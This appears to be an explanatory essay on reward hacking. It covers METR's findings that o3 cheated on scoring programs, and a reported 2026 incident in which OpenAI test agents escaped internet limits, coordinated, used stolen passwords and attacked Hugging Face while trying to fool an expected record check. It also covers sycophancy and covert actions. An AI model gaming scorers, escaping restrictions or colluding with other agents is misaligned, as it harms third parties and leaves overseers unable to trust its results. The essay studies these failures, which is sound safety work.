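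How often o3 cheated depended heavily on the tasks. METR found cheating in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a broad collection of software tasks. On RE-Bench, a set of harder research tasks, cheating was more than 43 times as common, which implies about 30% of runs. On one RE-Bench task, o3 eventually cheated in every run. METR suggests that cheating may have been more common on RE-Bench because o3 could see the whole scoring program, but the two sets of tasks also differed in difficulty and in the software around the model. METR may have missed some cases, since its two detection methods did not always find the same ones.

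The agent that steered a boat in circles around a lagoon had no information that its designers wanted it to finish the race. METR argues that this excuse no longer applies to language models. After o3 planned to cheat on one task, METR asked it ten times whether the plan followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. But on some other tasks, it consistently said that its cheating was what the user wanted.

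METR also tried telling o3 not to cheat on one task, with 20 runs for each version of the instructions. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reports that o3 planned to cheat in 80% of runs with the original instructions and in 95% when METR asked it to use only methods that the task's designer probably intended. A difference of three runs in 20 could easily be chance, so this does not show that the request made cheating more likely, but the request clearly failed to solve the problem. In another version, METR told o3 that its work would help scientists and have real consequences, and it still planned to cheat in 70% of runs.

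People who attempted METR's tasks earned more money for better scores, but METR knew of only one who had cheated in a similar way. They had easier ways to cheat, such as starting their timers late, and METR saw people do this on rare occasions.

METR gave o3 no reward during its tests, so the model could not have learned to cheat from them. METR infers that it learned to cheat in training, where similar behaviour had probably earned high scores. This fits Anthropic's experiments with exploitable tasks, but METR had not examined o3's training. The tests were probably more like the tasks used to train models to get high scores than the conversations used to train them to follow people's wishes. This could explain why the same model can promise never to cheat and then do it.

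### Why agents attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack software. The test allowed each agent to attack one assigned program in one specified way. But many agents escaped the restrictions on their internet access and found a way to communicate with each other. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the attack mainly to an internal research model running with reduced safeguards.

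OpenAI invited outside researchers to study what had happened. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined about 1,300 records of agents' actions and written reasoning. The investigators used another AI model to look for the reasons that 100 agents gave as they joined the attack. An agent could have several:

| Apparent reason | Agents out of 100 |
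|---|---|
| To learn about the scoring program or gain access to it | 97 |
| To find solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| To gain shared equipment or passwords | 66 |
| To explore in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| To carry out work assigned by another agent | 25 |
| To reset the program they had to attack | 25 |
| To help other agents | 21 |

Learning about the scorer was the main reason for about 60% of the agents. METR used an AI model to classify the agents' reasons and did not have time to check the results carefully. It warns that the model made mistakes and may have described the agents too charitably.

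Many of the agents had unintentionally been given impossible tasks. The test's creators estimate that 30–40% of its programs cannot be attacked in the required way. The agents soon worked out how to produce the answers anyway, but they believed that the scorer would check their records and reject any answer they had got improperly. Most of what they did next was an attempt to deceive this check, but OpenAI was not running it, and they could have submitted their answers and passed.

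The agents acted on a belief about how they would be graded, as the late versions of o3 did. This is further evidence for Christiano's view that training can produce systems that aim at high scores.

Other behaviour fits that view less well. Some agents risked failing their own tasks in experiments that could only help other agents learn about the scorer, which an agent that cared only about its own score should have refused to do. Several of them believed they had already lost their chance of passing, so they may have thought they had little to lose, but at least one gave up a large remaining budget after other agents pressed it to. A researcher pointed out to METR that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain situations. If that training explains why they took these risks, OpenAI had deliberately encouraged a habit that made the attack more effective.

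The agents usually understood that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. A few wrote about whether it was ethical. One decided not to take part, and another avoided deleting or restarting anything but kept using passwords it should not have had. METR found that such doubts very rarely changed what the agents did.

The investigators did not study how training had produced this behaviour, because that was outside the scope they had agreed with OpenAI. OpenAI's own technical report describes a possible cause. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, the company found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their own environment. OpenAI also calls reward hacking a common problem in its training and tests, and warns that persistence, which it values in an agent, can make bad behaviour worse.

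Impossible tasks may be especially harmful if they also occur in training. Suppose a scorer gives 1 point for a pass and 0 for anything else. On an impossible task, an agent that says it can't do the task always earns 0, while one that cheats and passes once in 20 attempts earns 0.05 on average. Training therefore favours cheating, however rarely it works.

OpenAI has since said it is expanding its use of graders that judge how an agent did a task as well as whether it succeeded. These graders reward an agent for correctly recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. If stopping on an impossible task earned 0.3 points, that would be well above the 0.05 for cheating. But the grader would have to distinguish impossible tasks from hard ones. If it gave 0.3 to every agent that called its task broken, an agent with a 20% chance of solving a hard but possible task would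 earn more on average by giving up.

OpenAI therefore kept using rewards but tied them more directly to good conduct. It has not yet published results showing how well this works on tasks unlike those used in training.

### Why these reports cannot isolate the reward

A company that changes a reward usually changes other things too. OpenAI tests many small adjustments separately and then combines them in one update. Ten adjustments can be combined in 1,024 ways, so most combinations go untested. The update that made GPT-4o sycophantic combined adjustments that had each looked like an improvement.

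The model also learns much before it receives any reward. Pretraining on text exposes it to honest and dishonest conduct, and supervised examples then teach it how an assistant usually responds. DeepSeek skipped the supervised examples for R1-Zero, but the model still began with what it had learned from text, including plenty of mathematics. In the experiments with random rewards, this earlier learning seems to have accounted for much of a Qwen model's improvement.

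Instructions and filters added after training can hide what a model learned from its rewards. OpenAI reduced GPT-4o's sycophancy with new instructions before replacing the model. One of the models in the Hugging Face attack, GPT-5.6 Sol, is a public product, but OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally check for hacking for the tests. METR thinks those filters would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions. A customer who sees the product refuse to hack something can't tell whether the refusal comes from its training or its filters.

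Outsiders rarely get the information needed to separate these causes. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators to ask whether particular reinforcement learning runs strengthened the misbehaviour, and whether the company's planned remedy would address the cause. METR could not ask either question in its own investigation. OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered and could remove confidential information, and it removed some details of how the main model had been trained. METR says OpenAI removed nothing else important to METR's conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise.

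Companies also decide which results to publish, and they have much more reason to announce a high score in mathematics than to describe a training run that taught a model nothing. Verma writes that the published record of this kind of training consists of the small fraction of runs that worked. Failures that customers notice are more likely to become public, as sycophancy and goblins did. The published cases can therefore show that rewards sometimes helped and sometimes went wrong, but they can't be used to calculate a failure rate.

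A company could isolate a reward's effect by training two copies of a model that differed only in the reward, then testing both without the usual filters. This would be expensive for a large model, but the company could limit it to the few rewards it suspects of causing harm.

### Correct answers and good conduct

Rewards have been most clearly successful when a computer or a person can easily recognise what the designers want. Lambert contrasts a question that has a right answer (who is the president of the United States?) with one that doesn't (which of two poems about an optimistic goldfish is better?). For the second kind of question, a reward model can only be as good a guide as the opinions it learned from.

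Honesty does not fit neatly into either group. It is not easy to check whether a model believes a statement, even when it is easy to check whether the statement is true. A user can click thumbs-up for a false compliment as readily as for a true one. OpenAI and Apollo Research trained models not to take covert actions, but the training reduced these actions much less in realistic conversations than in tests designed to reveal them.

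Staying within authorised limits is also difficult to reward because an agent could break them in countless ways while producing the one result that a programming task may check. METR scored its tasks automatically, but o3 still cheated because the scores measured the result and not how o3 had obtained it, so even a task with a checkable answer can reward bad conduct.

The acceptable rate of failure is also much lower for cheating than for wrong answers. Most users will be delighted with a model that gets only one mathematics problem in a hundred wrong. But if an agent cheats in 0.7% of its runs, as o3 did on METR's easier tasks, there is about a 50% chance that it will cheat at least once in 100 runs. For a company that runs tens of thousands of agents at a time, as OpenAI did in July, the same rate would mean at least 70 cheating agents for every 10,000. In OpenAI's case, one agent was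 enough to show the others where to find Hugging Face passwords.
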